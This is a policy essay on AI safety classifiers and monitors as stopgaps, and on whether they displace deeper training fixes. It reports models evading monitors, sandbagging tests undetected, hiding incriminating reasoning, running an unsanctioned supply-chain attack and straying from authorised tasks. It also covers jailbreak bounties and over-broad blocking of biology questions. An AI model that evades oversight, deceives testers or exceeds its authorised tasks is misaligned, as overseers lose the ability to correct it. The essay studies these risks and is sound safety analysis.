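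A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. A serious accident might teach people enough to prevent a worse one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the disaster. Also, if a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people and then a town of 30,000, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that cases like this are complicated, but answer that the village's destruction might put the town on its guard, and that AI that seems safe may attract money and reach a dangerous level sooner.

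This argument depends on failure being certain. Suppose the first failure would do 10 units of harm without a safety layer and 50 with one. If failure is certain either way, the layer is a mistake. But if the layer gives researchers time to reduce the chance of failure to 15%, the expected harm is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, which is less than 10. With these numbers, the layer is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure falls below 20%. The argument is much more troubling for a layer that stays in place indefinitely while the model under it becomes stronger.

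### What the classifiers bought for Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of security and infrastructure organisations. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and it released Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5's classifiers diverted requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with suspected distillation, which is the use of one model's answers to train a competitor. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch.

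Before the launch, a bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can stop attackers before they succeed.

The classifiers therefore allowed a very capable model to be released earlier. This supports the third premise of the climbing argument, because far fewer people would have had access to AI this powerful without the safeguards.

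Anthropic said it was blocking most biology and chemistry questions "for the time being", and in August it loosened the biology safeguards by making the classifier more precise. This reduced the excessive caution but left the safety layer in place.

The layer also lets Anthropic offer the same model in two versions. On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic gave selected cyberdefenders Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. If Anthropic had removed the model's hacking ability in training, it would have needed to train a second model for the defenders or use something like GRAM, the method that stores knowledge in removable modules.

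A filter may be the right permanent tool for an ability that some users legitimately need, much as a pharmacy keeps some medicines behind the counter. Calling the filter a stopgap makes more sense when it restrains a tendency that no legitimate user wants in the model, such as a willingness to disable a monitoring program.

Commercial pressure can make other temporary arrangements permanent. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on June 23 and charge for use. Instead, from July 20, it included the model in its more expensive plans. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. The original plan was a response to scarce computing power, not a safety measure, but the same pressure could plausibly make a company reluctant to withdraw a model for retraining.

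Pressure can also end a safeguard too early. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic retreated one day after the launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers had good reason to object to undisclosed limits, but the episode suggests that a company may remove a layer that annoys users before a better replacement is ready.

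### A government stops a model, and a filter brings it back

The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak shows how regulation can come to focus on an add-on safety layer. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the launch, and lifted them on June 30. In between, Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier that blocks the reported technique. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

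A better filter was a reasonable remedy here, since weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Changing the model's pretraining would have taken far longer and might have made it worse at ordinary programming. But the case also set a precedent, because a new classifier helped satisfy officials who had been worried enough to stop a leading model. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model.

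Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. This should make official tests more realistic. It could also encourage officials to focus more on the protected product than on the underlying model, unless they test the model separately.

### How strong the model underneath has become

Tests with the safeguards switched off show what a model could do if its safety layer failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models attacked a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly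 defended network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. The result also doesn't show whether the public version, which has its safeguards on, could do the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

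OpenAI's safeguards can keep GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to it, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills could become available between January and April 2027, and people could run it without OpenAI's filters.

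A few months is too short for Bengio's second step. He said in January 2026 that his approach could work in "a reasonable number of years" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). But a few months may still be valuable for another kind of deep fix. Defenders can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software, which would protect them from any attacker, including one with an open-weight model.

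Layers that guard against a model's own unwanted behaviour face a different time limit, because the model may learn to get round them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It also deliberately did badly on tests without being detected. These results came mostly from tests that pushed the model to misbehave, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. But they suggest that monitoring based on written reasoning could become less useful even if the company keeps it.

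That kind of protection is needed. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute examined why Mythos 5 had carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). Anthropic's automated assessment at launch had found little misaligned behaviour in the model. Since Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, its classifiers may be masking a similar tendency.

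### Have developers kept working on the model itself?

OpenAI has kept changing how it trains its models despite having good add-on filters, which suggests that layers don't simply replace deeper work. Its model card for gpt-oss (2025) describes removing harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the pretraining data with filters originally built for GPT-4o. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports safety changes at every stage, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It calls this training its main protection against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

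OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests also suggest that the model itself has improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell by almost four fifths. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques for robustness. These refusals do not remove the model's hacking ability, however, as the tests on the simulated network showed.

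Progress on the model's own behaviour is harder to judge. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. But the AI Security Institute found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Both findings may be right, because a model can behave better in everyday work and worse in a particular kind of hacking task.

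There is little public information about pretraining. The summary of training content that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra under the EU's AI Act describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but not what the filter removed or how well it worked. Anthropic's main publication on the subject, the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, was an experiment with modest results. Neither company appears to have released a model trained on the kind of objective Bengio proposes.

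The best evidence that safety layers have not made companies complacent is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI already ran monitors on its agents and could have tried to rely on them to catch this behaviour, but it held the model back and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The short interval suggests that OpenAI corrected the fault by training an existing model further rather than starting again from different data.

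Funding for a more radical change has also grown. LawZero had raised about US$30 million by its launch in June 2025, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, and added only about US$5 million in the following months. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). Both governments evidently still saw a need for an alternative even as filters improved.

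The commitment is large enough for the proof of concept Bengio wants, but not for a full-scale model, which would cost billions of dollars. So far, work on safety layers and work on deeper fixes have grown in parallel, but the most ambitious of the deeper work remains far smaller than the work on layers.

### How to keep a stopgap temporary

Aviation regulators have a way to stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent. When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can order airlines to inspect the suspect part repeatedly, which lets the aircraft keep flying. It can also set a deadline for replacing the part. The replacement, which the agency calls a terminating action, ends the inspections.

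A regulator could treat an AI safeguard the same way. It might let a company run an agent that sometimes tries to disable its monitors, provided a guardrail blocks those attempts, but withdraw permission after 18 months unless a new version behaves acceptably with the guardrail off. The company could choose how to meet the test, such as by changing the data, the post-training or the objective.

Such a deadline would suit some dangers better than others. It makes sense for tampering with an off switch, since no customer needs that behaviour. It could also work for a narrow body of knowledge about biological weapons. For hacking, it might amount to a ban on good programming models, because nobody knows how to remove the ability to attack software without damaging the ability to repair it. The deadline might also arrive before a solution does. The regulator would then have to withdraw a useful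 product or grant an extension, and a series of extensions would make the stopgap permanent.

A company can set a similar condition for itself before it releases a model. Before using a new model internally, OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block it. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay when a model does badly in alignment tests. This condition encourages deeper work because a better filter around the model should not change the result. But OpenAI writes the test and sets the pass mark, so it could lower the mark under competitive pressure. A model that recognises the test might also behave well only until it has passed.

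No major AI law or company framework appears to set a date by which a developer must replace an add-on safety layer with a change to the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year, but lets them choose their safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice gives both training-data filtering and input and output filters as examples of how to do this, but does not require a developer to move from one to the other. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

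Governments could more easily introduce a smaller legal duty, requiring developers to publish at each annual review how their models perform with the add-on layers switched off. UK AISI has shown with its network test that this is possible. If the results got worse each year while the protected product looked just as safe, customers and regulators would know they were relying more on the layer.

A law that requires a deeper fix can succeed only if a working fix exists. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage, and that a demonstrably safe way to build capable AI would make regulation much easier. Until someone demonstrates such a method, a regulator can set a deadline for replacing a guardrail but cannot tell companies what to replace it with.
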